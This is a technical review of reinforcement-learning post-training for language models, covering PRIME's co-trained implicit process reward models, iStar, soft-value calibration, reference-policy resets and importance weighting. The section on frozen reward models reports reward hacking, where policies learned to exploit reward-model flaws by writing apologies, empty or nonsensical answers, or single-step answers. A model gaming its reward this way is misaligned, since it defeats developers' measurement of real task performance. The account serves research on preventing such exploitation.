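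Pessimism hinders exploration because it steers the agent away from actions on which the critics disagree. Nauman and Cygan's method, DAC, therefore trains two actors. The optimistic actor maximizes the critics' mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation and collects all the new data. The pessimistic actor maximizes a lower estimate, supplies the actions for the critics' training targets, and is the one the researchers evaluate. A KL penalty keeps the optimistic actor close enough to the pessimistic one for the collected data to be useful, and DAC adjusts both the penalty and the degree of optimism during training.

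Across 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, DAC matched the best competing method's final performance with 60% as many training steps. It took about 15% more computing time than SAC, a standard method with one actor. Using the optimistic actor for everything reduced performance to 8% of the full method's level with two updates per step, and to 17% with sixteen. Removing the KL penalty reduced it to 42% and 77%, respectively. Optimism thus helped to collect data but worked poorly for the final policy.

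### Both averages in one calculation

In KL-regularized training, a developer can combine uncertainty about rewards with the usual average over rollouts. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B from the earlier example half the time each, and β = 0.5. The soft value then depends on how the developer combines the three scores for A:

| Rule for combining the scores | Effective reward of A | V* |
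|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic formula | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Mean | 0.600 | 0.552 |
| Optimistic formula | 0.737 | 0.632 |

The developer can choose any row. Within a row, the source of the rollouts determines the formula for V*, which is optimistic if the rollouts come from the reference policy and pessimistic if they come from the optimized policy.

If the reference policy always gave answer A, the rewards would not vary between rollouts, and V* would equal the effective reward of A under either formula. But the reward models would still give A different scores, so the pessimistic rule would lower its reward from 0.6 to 0.406. More human labels could reduce the differences between these scores, whereas the gap between V* and the mean reward of the rollouts remains even when every reward is known exactly.

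Scoring each rollout with one randomly chosen reward model mixes the two averages, as a noisy grader does. The optimistic formula then gives 0.632 on reference rollouts, as if the developer had chosen to be optimistic about the rewards.

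## PRIME: training the reward model and the policy together

Checking solutions for correctness can reveal errors that all the reward models in an ensemble share. PRIME, the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025), checks the policy's new answers at every iteration, updates an implicit PRM on the results, and rewards the policy with both the results and the PRM's scores. It is the main documented case of training an implicit PRM together with the policy.

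### Frozen reward models

A frozen reward model was trained on answers from an earlier policy. As training shifts the current policy towards high scores, its answers become less like the reward model's training data, and the scores become less reliable. Cui and colleagues cite Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) on the resulting overoptimization, and Jan Leike and coauthors (2018) for the idea of improving the reward model while the policy trains.

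Policies can exploit very simple errors in reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one policy learned to write empty or nonsensical answers that its PRM scored highly, while another wrote a single reasoning step and stopped. The type of exploit depended mainly on the labels in the PRM's training data.

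*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on the scores of frozen PRMs, without access to the correct answers. With each of three PRMs, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within 40 steps. With one of them, it rose to 55.2% before falling.

Updating an ordinary PRM during training would require new step labels each time. An implicit PRM can get all its labels from a program that checks mathematics and programming answers, so PRIME can train the reward model and the policy on the same rollouts.

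### One iteration

The policy, the PRM and the reference policy all start as copies of one language model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the SFT model. Each iteration then has six steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy. The main run used four.
2. Check the final result of each mathematics answer and run each program on test cases. The outcome reward r_o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
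3. Filter the prompts by the share of their answers that are correct.
4. Give each token of the remaining answers the score β log(π_φ/π_ref), using the two models' probabilities for that token.
5. Update the PRM by cross-entropy, so that σ(r_φ(y)) moves towards the outcome reward.
6. Combine the outcome rewards and token scores into an advantage for each token, and update the policy with PPO's clipped loss.

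In the main version, each answer's advantage is computed relative to the other answers to the same prompt, a method called RLOO. If two of four answers are correct, each correct one gets an outcome advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and each wrong one gets −0.67. If all four are correct or all are wrong, the outcome advantages are zero. At each token, the PRM contributes the sum of its scores from that token to the end of the answer, again relative to the other answers.

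By default, PRIME computes the token scores with the PRM before updating it. Recomputing them after the update made the PRM more accurate on the same answers but hardly changed the policy's training reward.

### Three distributions

Earlier estimates involved two policies, but PRIME has three distributions:

| Distribution | Role | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, π_θ | writes the answers | policy update in every iteration |
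| PRM, π_φ | numerator of the score | cross-entropy update in every iteration |
| Reference policy, π_ref | denominator of the score | none in the standard version |

At the start, π_ref, π_φ and π_θ are identical, so every token score is zero and PRIME is the same as training on outcomes alone. Later they diverge. With r_φ as the reward, the PRM's value for a partial answer still equals both the optimistic formula over π_ref's continuations and the pessimistic formula over π_φ's. But the rollouts come from π_θ, so neither formula applies to them directly.

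In the two-token example, the value after "factor" is 0.235. Suppose the probability of writing 12 next is 0.5 under the reference policy, 0.9 under π_φ, and 0.7 under the current policy. Applied to the current policy's continuations, the optimistic formula gives 0.374 and the pessimistic formula gives −0.083.

The current policy is not approaching the optimized policy of earlier sections either, because Cui and colleagues set the policy's KL coefficient to zero. The temperature β therefore appears only in the PRM's score and does not penalize changes to the policy.

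### Gains over outcome-only training

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 240 training steps, the average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming tests was:

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

PRIME helped with all four algorithms, including REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which doesn't compare answers. Some of the tests are small, however. On two competition tests, Cui and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts per problem to reduce the noise. RLOO with PRIME scored 17.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.4% for RLOO alone, and 49.2% on AMC, compared with 43.8%.

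Updating the PRM lengthened each step from 531 to 680 seconds. But PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to match the final training reward of outcome-only RLOO, so it took about half the time. After 592 steps, the model averaged 48.9% on the mathematics tests, up from 32.2% before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, trained from the same base model using a 72-billion-parameter reward model, averaged 43.8%.

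PRIME doesn't seem to need a large PRM. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

### Frozen and updated PRMs

To isolate the effect of updating, Cui and colleagues first trained an implicit PRM, EurusPRM, from the SFT model with 500,000 additional examples. They compared three training runs: one with EurusPRM frozen, one with EurusPRM updated in every iteration, and one with a PRM that started as the plain SFT model and was also updated. They paired correct with wrong answers from the policy's rollouts and measured how often the PRM scored the correct answer higher.

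The frozen PRM's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the accuracy of both updated PRMs rose. The policy did better with the updated EurusPRM than with the frozen one, and best with the PRM that started as the SFT model.

Each run trains its own policy, so the three PRMs soon score different answers. A frozen PRM could lose accuracy partly because a better policy makes subtler mistakes. But the updated PRMs also scored answers from improving policies and became more accurate, so the comparison is good evidence for updating the PRM.

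EurusPRM's extra training data did not help, which is more surprising. Cui and colleagues suggest that changes in the distribution of answers do less harm to a PRM that starts from the same model as the policy and trains only on that policy's answers. Another possible reason is that this PRM's scores start at zero, so it cannot skew the policy's training before it has learned anything. Its scores would stay at zero if it were frozen, so comparing it with outcome-only RLOO also tests the effect of updating it.

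### The PRM as a reward and as a baseline

A partial answer's value can serve as a baseline, which the trainer subtracts from the outcome reward, or it can supply extra rewards. Cui and colleagues compared these uses with REINFORCE. Let q(y_<t) be the PRM's value just before token t. As a baseline, it gives the advantage

A_t = r_o(y) − q(y_<t).

As a source of rewards, it adds the scores of all tokens from t onwards. Each score is the difference between two successive values, so the sum is r_φ(y) − q(y_<t), and the advantage is

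A_t = r_o(y) + r_φ(y) − q(y_<t).

The second version gave clearly higher training rewards. It averaged 37.8% on the seven tests, compared with 36.6% when the baseline was the PRM, 35.8% when it was an ordinary value network, and 36.0% with no baseline.

Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. The two formulas differ only by r_φ(y), the score of the finished answer. The term q(y_<t) depends only on tokens already written, so it cancels from the average gradient when the answers come from the current policy, as the error in a baseline does in A*-PO. The cancellation is approximate in PRIME because it takes four gradient steps on each batch. The comparison therefore supports adding a learned score for the finished answer. The step-by-step values may still reduce noise, but they do not change the direction of the average update.

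The PRIME paper describes the token scores as potential-based reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The best policy is only guaranteed to stay the same if the added rewards have the same total for every answer to a prompt. In PRIME the total is r_φ(y), which varies between answers, so the PRM can change which answers the policy learns to favour.

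PURE, another method for training with PRMs, uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that when imperfect step rewards are added up, their errors accumulate, and the policy can exploit a step whose reward is much too high. This objection applies less to PRIME, which trains the sum itself with cross-entropy, although only on answers that the policy has sampled.

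### A constant offset for each prompt

As with other implicit PRMs, normalization shifts the scores by an offset. Cui and colleagues write the best attainable score as r_o(y) + c, where c depends only on the prompt, and argue that c cancels because PRIME compares answers to the same prompt.

The cancellation is exact when the comparison uses the scores of whole answers. The GRPO version of PRIME instead subtracts an average score per token, so the result depends on length. Suppose two answers of 100 and 300 tokens have the same offset of −0.4. Before GRPO's final rescaling, the subtraction leaves −0.13 for the short answer and +0.4 for the long one, so the offset favors the longer answer instead of canceling.

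The formula r_o(y) + c is also a simplification, because it implies that correct answers score exactly 1 more than wrong ones, while cross-entropy keeps falling as this gap widens. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible PRM, π_φ would give wrong answers zero probability. For small β, π_φ would be approximately the current policy restricted to correct answers, because those are the answers it trains on.

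With a fixed reference policy, correct answers would then have different scores. If β = 0.05 and the current policy is right half the time, a correct answer that is as common as it was under π_ref would score about 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035. One that has become ten times as common would score about 0.05 × log 20 = 0.150. The PRM would thus favour correct answers that have already become more common, which could reduce variety. When Cui and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, training levelled off after about 50 steps. They suspected a loss of diversity but did not test whether the PRM contributed to it.

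The PRIME paper also tests the DPO loss, which already cancels the offset while the PRM is being trained. After 96 steps, the policies averaged 32.4% with DPO and 32.3% with cross-entropy. The paper keeps cross-entropy because it uses less memory.

### Accuracy and calibration

The rising accuracy of the updated PRMs is evidence that they rank answers well. Calibration is a stricter requirement, because multiplying every score by ten, or adding the same number to all of them, would change the predicted values without changing the accuracy.

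For finished answers, a calibration test would compare the predicted probability σ(r_φ(y)) with the share of answers that are correct. As explained earlier, normalization makes a PRM with a small β likely to fail this test. At β = 0.05, the mean score of the current policy's correct answers can reach 1 only if the distribution of those answers is at least 20 nats from the reference policy. A score of 1 corresponds to a predicted probability of 73%.

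For partial answers, the calibration test must also specify which policy completes them. Suppose the reference policy completes a partial answer correctly 20% of the time and the current policy does so 50% of the time. At β = 0.05, the soft value is 0.92. Apart from the offset, a PRM could be calibrated to only one of these three values. The test would have to use checked outcomes, since the optimistic formula holds automatically for r_φ. PRIME trains the PRM only on the current policy's answers, so the PRM's scores for other continuations that π_ref would write depend on how well it generalizes. Cui and colleagues report no calibration test of either kind.

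Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, come closer to one. They trained implicit PRMs alongside policies that converse with a simulated user. Among conversations that began with the same prompt, the rank correlation between the PRM's scores and the outcomes quickly reached 0.5 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect ranking. They also tracked the scores of a fixed set of 400 conversations during training and, for each prompt, fitted a straight line relating scores to outcomes. The slope kept fluctuating, so the same difference in outcome corresponded to a larger or smaller difference in score at different times.

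PRIME compares answers with each other, which removes a constant offset in the scores but not a change of scale. If all the scores doubled, the PRM would have twice as much influence relative to the outcome reward. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a co-training method with an explicit calibration target. It fits a separate value output to the mean reward of the current policy's answers to each prompt.

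### A reference policy that moves

Cui and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed reference policy with the policy that had just generated the answers. The two versions reached similar training rewards over about 350 steps. The moving reference needs no separate reference model, because sampling already produces the required probabilities, but the fixed one makes it possible to measure how far the policy has moved from the SFT model.

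With the moving reference, the rollouts come from π_ref, so the optimistic formula applies directly to them. Under the idealized assumptions above, all correct answers to a prompt would have the same score, β log(1/p), where p is the current success rate. The values may not be equally well calibrated even when training rewards are similar, because training uses only differences between answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use a moving reference as standard. Their method, iStar, first appeared in 2025 and trains language-model agents that act over many turns. It differs from PRIME in three other ways:

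- The PRM learns from pairs of better and worse trajectories with the DPO loss, so outcomes do not have to be simply right or wrong.
- A whole turn, including the agent's reasoning and its action, gets one score.
- The software standardizes the turn scores across a group of trajectories before adding them to the standardized outcome reward.

The environment's replies cancel from the ratio, as in Xiong and colleagues' version of DPO, so the optimistic formula still holds for r_φ when the replies are random. But trajectories that succeed by luck can give the PRM a misleading signal during training.

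The experiments used a simulated online shop, WebShop, and a box-pushing puzzle. With 7-billion-parameter models, the success rates over three runs were:

| Method | WebShop | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome reward only | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | – |
| GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical states | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

Liu and colleagues report no PRIME result for the puzzle because they applied PRIME only to tasks with binary outcomes. In role-played social conversations, iStar raised the score for achieving difficult goals from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 with GPT-4o as its partner. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or increases of about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%.

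Liu and colleagues argue that training both models on the current policy's rollouts keeps the scores "calibrated to the agent's behavior". They do not measure calibration or compare the moving reference with a fixed one. The standardization also removes the level and scale of the scores before they are used to train the policy. A version of iStar that scores individual tokens provides indirect evidence about the choice of reference. In a single run it reached 82.0% on WebShop, close to PRIME's 81.5%, while the full method reached 89.1% in the same set of tests, so scoring whole turns probably matters more than the choice of reference policy or loss.

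Adding a KL penalty to the policy's objective lowered iStar's success rate on WebShop from 89.1% to 82.8%. Liu and colleagues think agents need to be free to behave very differently from the original language model. But without the penalty, as in PRIME, the policy has no KL-regularized optimum to approach.

### Later comparisons with PRIME

Wang and colleagues also tested PRIME on their conversational tasks, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. In each cell, the left number is the result with the outcome reward only and the right number is the result with PRIME:

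| Algorithm | Mathematics tutoring (accuracy) | Document writing (BLEU) | Medical advice (diagnosis score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.8 / 22.6 | 40.6 / 41.9 | 58.4 / 52.1 |
| RLOO | 29.1 / 29.8 | 37.4 / 41.0 | 65.1 / 61.4 |
| GRPO | 26.4 / 30.2 | 39.3 / 39.5 | 66.4 / 56.4 |

BLEU measures how closely the written document matches a target text. PRIME improved five of the nine results but worsened all three medical results. Wang and colleagues attribute this to token scores that fluctuate from one update to the next. Summing the scores within each turn made them more stable and raised the medical result with GRPO to 67.6. Using the turn totals only to divide the outcome reward among the turns raised it to 71.7.

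The turn totals also agreed reasonably well with human judgement. Three experts chose the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the PRM's highest and lowest totals matched 47 of their 64 choices. Random choices would match about 16. A PRM can therefore identify useful turns even when its scores for single tokens are unreliable and its scale is unstable.

Co-training does not require an implicit PRM. *Cooper* (2025) co-trains the policy with an explicit reward model, which is given a reference answer when scoring the policy's answers. *RL Tango* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier that evaluates each step, alternating the verifier's updates with the policy's. With the same base model and training data as PRIME, RL Tango did better on every benchmark in the comparison. The verifier's scores do not come from a log ratio, so neither exponential formula describes them.

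## How value estimates drift as the policy changes, and how to correct them

PRIME compares answers to the same prompt, so the absolute level of its scores hardly matters. The level does matter when a developer uses the scores as values, for example to set a baseline or decide how many answers to sample. The developer then has to choose which quantity the scores should estimate, and some of the possible quantities change during training.

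### Three calibration targets

For a given prompt or partial answer, a value model can be calibrated to any of three quantities:

- **The current policy's success rate**, which changes with every update.
- **The reference policy's success rate**, which stays fixed as long as the reference policy does.
- **The soft value V\***, which is fixed for a given reference policy, reward and β.

For the prompt with a reference success rate of 0.2 and β = 0.5, the three targets when training reaches π* are 0.649 for the current policy's success rate, 0.2 for the reference policy's, and 0.412 for V*. A model that outputs 0.412 is right about V*, but its output is about twice the reference policy's success rate and well below the current policy's. A single test can also mislead. Near λ = 0.51, about halfway from π_ref to π*, the current policy succeeds 41.2% of the time, so a model that tracks the current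 success rate would pass a test against V* at that moment but fail it before and after.

With binary rewards, the optimistic formula converts a reference success rate into a soft value, but it works only for single prompts, not for averages over prompts. Suppose a model predicts 0.2 for two prompts whose true reference success rates are 0 and 0.4. The model is calibrated to the reference success rate because the true rates average 0.2. But the soft values are 0 and 0.634, which average 0.317, while converting the prediction gives 0.412.

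Mistaking V* for the reference policy's success rate can lead to sampling too few answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses predicted success rates to choose how many answers a model should write. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, a policy with success rate p needs log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts. The reference policy in the example needs 21. Someone who used V* as p would stop at 9 and have only an 87% chance of a correct answer.

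A partial answer's success probability is the chance that a particular language model completes it correctly. Off-the-shelf process reward models (PRMs) do not take the identity of that model as an input. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and actual success across groups of similar predictions. On MATH-500, the same 7-billion-parameter PRM had an ECE of 0.098 with one Qwen model and 0.279 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On the harder AIME problems, the ECE reached 0.508 for one model, and most of the errors were overestimates.

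In the sampling experiment, the small Llama model solved 47.6% of MATH-500 problems when the PRM picked the best of 64 answers. When Park and colleagues used the uncorrected PRM to set the number of answers, the model wrote about one per problem and solved 22.8%. Retraining the PRM's output layer on the model's own completions raised accuracy to 46.2%, with 64% as many answers as best-of-64. They calibrated the PRM for fixed models, so recalibrating it for a policy in training would require new completions as the policy changed.

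### The drift of the optimistic formula

Suppose a developer starts with reference rollouts, applies the optimistic formula correctly, and then keeps the formula while the rollouts come from the improving policy. The task, the reward and V* stay the same, but the estimate rises:

| λ | Current success rate | Optimistic formula | Pessimistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.412 | 0.095 |
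| 0.25 | 0.292 | 0.526 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.638 | 0.215 |
| 0.75 | 0.528 | 0.738 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.819 | 0.412 |

The formula adds the benefit of training to rollouts that already include some of it. The resulting rise in the optimistic column could be mistaken for the prompt becoming easier.

On older rollouts, a regression like the one in A*-PO would pass the error in V̂ on to the policy, because the target probabilities sum to 0.635 instead of 1 when V̂ = 0.638.

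The pessimistic formula drifts too, but towards the correct value, which it reaches only at π*.

### A correction for intermediate policies

For a policy on the path, both errors can be removed. Since π_λ is proportional to π_ref · exp(λr/β), averaging a further exponential over its rollouts gives a ratio of two normalizing constants:

E_λ[exp(s·r/β)] = Z_{λ+s} / Z_λ.

Choosing s = 1 − λ gives Z_1/Z_λ, and choosing s = −λ gives Z_0/Z_λ. Dividing the first by the second cancels Z_λ, and Z_0 is 1, so

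V* = β log E_λ[exp((1 − λ)r/β)] − β log E_λ[exp(−λr/β)].

The first term estimates the remaining path, and the second adds the part already covered. At λ = 0 only the optimistic formula remains, and at λ = 1 only the pessimistic one.

At λ = 0.5 the success rate is 0.405. The first average is 0.595 + 0.405 × 2.718 = 1.695, and half its logarithm is 0.264. The second average is 0.595 + 0.405 × 0.368 = 0.744, and half its logarithm is −0.148. Subtracting the second half-logarithm from the first gives 0.264 − (−0.148) = 0.412, as required.

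With N rollouts, the large-sample variance of the estimate of V*/β is 0.84/N, compared with 1.26/N for reference rollouts and 0.88/N for optimized ones. The sampling biases of the two logarithms also nearly cancel.

For binary rewards, the correction is simpler in log-odds. Moving along the path adds λ/β to the log-odds of success, so subtracting λ/β recovers the reference policy's success rate. The optimistic formula can then be applied to that rate. In the example, a success rate of 0.405 has log-odds of −0.386. Subtracting 1 gives −1.386, the log-odds of 0.2.

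λ is hard to know. Assuming λ = 0.4 when the true value is 0.5 gives 0.457. One λ also may not fit every prompt. If training raises one prompt's success rate from 20% to 40% and another's from 50% to 90%, the corresponding values of λ at β = 0.5 are 0.49 and 1.10.

Log-probabilities can supply λ, because on the path

log(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) = λr(y)/β − log Z_λ.

At λ = 0.5 the log ratio is 0.705 for every correct answer and −0.295 for every wrong one. The difference of 1 equals λ/β. In a real model, answers with the same reward have different log ratios. A wide spread means the policy has left the path, and the general correction then requires importance weights. The intermediate formula follows from the algebra of the path, but none of the co-training methods described so far uses it.

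### Resetting the reference policy

Developers can also make the current policy the new reference policy, which changes the objective to match the estimate. If they reset the reference policy to π*, 0.819 is the correct soft value of the new objective.

Training on this objective multiplies the original reference probabilities by exp(r/β) a second time, so the new optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(2r/β). This is the same as the optimal policy for the original reference at half the temperature, β = 0.25, and its success rate is 93.2%.

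The two objectives have the same optimal policy but different soft values. With the original reference policy and β = 0.25, the soft value is 0.615, the average of 0.412 and 0.819. After the reset it is 0.819, because the objective no longer includes a penalty for the first stage of training. Values from before and after a reset are therefore not comparable, even for the same prompt.

Each additional reset weakens the restraint further. A third stage would raise the success rate to 99.0%, at an effective temperature of 0.167. If the reward model overrates some answers, repeated resets let the policy move further and further towards them.

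Trainers nevertheless have reasons to reset. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss in long runs, so the policy barely changes. It therefore periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets led to flatter regions of the objective, where the reward model was more accurate, and improved a summarization model. Their theoretical explanation assumes continuous actions, which language models do not have. If every stage ran to its optimum, a lower temperature would give the same policy without resets, so the benefit probably comes from the route training takes or from stopping before the optimum.

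Gao and colleagues tested their co-training method with a fixed reference policy and with a moving one, the policy that had just generated the answers. The moving reference raised average accuracy on mathematics tests from 15.2% to 16.7% with Qwen3-0.6B and from 3.8% to 4.8% with Llama 3.2 1B. In PRIME, the choice between a fixed and a moving reference made little difference to training rewards. These results measure the policy's performance and do not show whether the values were calibrated.

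### Measurements during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured a reward model's calibration throughout a reinforcement learning run, which they say no one had done before. The reward model, built by their employer, reads a finished answer and outputs the probability that it is correct. They adjusted its outputs using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 100 steps. A separate program checked all 25,600 answers without affecting the training.

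The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074. A second judge, which used the same underlying model but read probabilities from its next-token predictions, had an ECE of 0.141 in its own run. The first judge's mean reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no upward drift. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as with a reward based on the correct answers.

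This is good evidence that a frozen reward model can stay fairly well calibrated over a short run with a modest change in the policy. It is weaker evidence about value models. Whether a finished answer is correct does not depend on the policy, so only the mix of answers changed for the reward model. A value model predicts the probability that a partial answer will end up correct, and that probability also changes with the policy.

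Even for finished answers, the mix of correct and incorrect ones can affect how well the judge's estimates match true accuracy. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original model usually failed, the judge's mean estimated probability of correctness was 0.28, while true accuracy was 0.17. The answers used to adjust the judge were 36% correct. The judge overestimated accuracy when correct answers were rarer than that, and slightly underestimated it in the main run, where they were more common. A change in the base rate would produce this pattern.

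In the running example, the reference policy answers correctly 20% of the time. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. Then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45% of the reference policy's accepted answers are correct. If training on checked outcomes raises the policy's success rate to 64.9%, 86% of the answers the same verifier accepts are correct, so a predicted probability of 45%, which was calibrated at the start, is now far too low.

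If the verifier's decisions serve as the reward, training makes all accepted answers more likely by the same factor, including the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct therefore stays at 45%, and the policy's success rate reaches only 38.8%. The verifier's false-positive rate rises from 30% to 76%, because the policy writes more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

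In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) present PRISM, a training method for PRMs that targets false positives. They call their approach "policy-aware", meaning that a PRM should be judged by its effect on search and policy training. They prove that, with a binary verifier, false positives limit the accuracy that best-of-N selection can reach as the number of samples grows, whereas false negatives only slow its improvement. In the example above, this limit is 45%.

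PRISM learns from pairs of correct and incorrect steps that follow the same partial answer. Some of the incorrect steps are taken from later in the same solution, so they may be true but come too early. On PRMBench, a test of step-level errors, PRISM reduced the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1%. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two steps' scores, so adding a constant to every score after a given partial answer would not change the loss. PRISM therefore does not calibrate a model to any of the three targets, and a PRM that is policy-aware in this sense does not necessarily predict a particular policy's success.

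### Separating rollouts and keeping reference samples

The easiest precaution is to record which policy produced each rollout, along with the sampling settings and log-probabilities. Without this record, a developer may pool rollouts that need different formulas. In the example, an equal mixture of reference and optimized rollouts has a success rate of 0.424. The optimistic formula then gives 0.656, which overestimates V* and doesn't match the soft value computed with either policy as the reference.

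The method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* avoids pooling by deleting all stored rollouts whenever the text-generating copy of the model receives new weights. This discards data, but each estimate comes from a single policy. The method worked with a lag of up to 400 gradient updates and matched a strong programming model with about a third as many training generations. The experiments evaluated the training method as a whole, so they don't show how the deletion rule alone affects calibration.

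The record should also include the temperature β, because a number labelled V* is ambiguous without it. According to *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, this method, like A*-PO, uses a higher β to calculate the advantage than to regularize the policy.

A continuing supply of reference rollouts produces a correct estimate, but records alone do not. To estimate values for whole prompts, Brantley and colleagues needed these rollouts only once, before training. A value model for partial answers needs more of them during training, because the current policy keeps writing beginnings that the reference policy rarely produced. The reference policy can complete a sample of these beginnings, as it does in Q♯, and a program can check the results.

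The main drawback is having to generate text that does not train the policy directly. For the example prompt, 400 reference rollouts give V* with a standard error of about 0.028. Checking every prompt this precisely would take a lot of compute, but a small fixed set would be enough to detect drift. The method fails for prompts that the reference policy almost never solves. Experiments with A*-PO and Q♯ have tested reference rollouts as a source of values, but using them to regularly check a co-trained reward model is still only a proposal that follows from the formulas.

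### Importance weighting

If both policies' probabilities are available, a developer can correct the current policy's rollouts with the importance weights π_ref/π, as in soft Q-learning. This doesn't require λ or new rollouts. On the ideal path, the weights even reduce noise, because they cancel part of the variation in exp(r/β). At λ = 0.5, the relative variance is 0.25 with the weights and 0.77 without them.

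Real policies also change in ways unrelated to reward, such as wording and length. If the log ratios of answers with equal rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the relative variance of the weights is about 8,100, and estimating the average to within 10% would take about 800,000 rollouts. Gao and colleagues derive the weighted formula for their reward model but reject it for this reason. They prefer the moving reference, for which every weight is 1, though that changes the value being estimated.

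Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested importance weights for a different purpose. They wanted a reward model that was accurate on the current policy's answers without collecting new preference labels. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to write. They also reset the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. With a 1-billion-parameter model, one run of each variant gave these win rates against the summaries in the dataset:

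| Variant | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, value network and optimizer restarted | 60.0% |
| PPO, reference policy reset | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Resetting the reference policy accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained by the two-stage method. The importance weights were almost equal because Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama raised them to the power 0.001 to limit their variance. An answer pair e⁵⁰ times as likely under the new policy would count only 5% more. The full method clearly outperformed PPO in repeated runs (73.6% against 62.9%), but this is weak evidence for importance weighting. The method also requires the original policy's probabilities for every labelled answer, which may not exist for preference data from other sources.

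*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO without such a ratio. This sped up training and improved the true reward. Like the weighted retraining, the method aims to make the reward model accurate on new answers, but it does not specify which policy's success a partial score should predict.

### Comparing forward and reverse estimates

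A developer with rollouts from both policies can compare the optimistic formula's estimate on the reference rollouts with the pessimistic formula's estimate on the current ones. This takes little extra work if reference rollouts already exist, but a gap between the estimates could come from either incomplete training or randomness in the environment. Physicists routinely make this kind of comparison, but its use with a co-trained reward model is supported only by a derivation.

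Regularized returns provide a more specific test. They are equal for all answers to a prompt once the policy is optimal, so their spread over stored answers shows how far a policy still in training is from optimal on those answers.

Tang and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Richemond and coauthors for data with only one answer per prompt. It learns a value V(x) together with the policy by minimizing the squared difference between the reward and V(x) + β log(π/π_ref). At the joint optimum, the policy is π* and V(x) is V*.

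Before that point, the learned value depends on the policy and the source of the answers. With fresh answers from the current policy, the best V(x) is the mean regularized return. This value approaches V* from below, whereas the uncorrected optimistic formula starts at V* and moves away. The approach requires a value network. It has worked for training policies, but its intermediate values are not estimates of V*.

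### Anchoring the offset for each prompt

Reward models trained on preferences have another source of drift, because their scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant. Adding 3 to the rewards of all answers to a prompt raises V* by 3 but does not change any predicted preference or the optimized policy, so preference data cannot determine the level of V*.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses V* while fitting the reward model. It favours rewards with a high V* when the policy can gather new data and a low V* when the data are fixed. An arbitrary constant in the reward would make that preference meaningless, so the method requires the reward to average zero over prompts and a fixed calibration policy's responses. The average soft value then equals −β times the calibration policy's average of log(π*/π_ref).

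For the example prompt, with π_ref as the calibration policy, the centred rewards are 0.8 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one, and V* is 0.212. Adding back the reference policy's known success rate of 0.2 restores the uncentred value of 0.412. The calibration policy has to stay fixed, because centring the rewards on the current policy's answers would make V* fall from 0.212 at the start of training to −0.237 at π*, even though the task had not changed.

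Such an anchor requires a few checked reference rollouts per prompt, and any error in their average passes directly into V*. The anchor corrects the level of the rewards but not their scale, so if all the centred rewards doubled, V* would rise from 0.212 to 0.831. Cen and colleagues' complete method improved results on summarization and question answering, but they used the anchor to define the objective, not to calibrate predictions.

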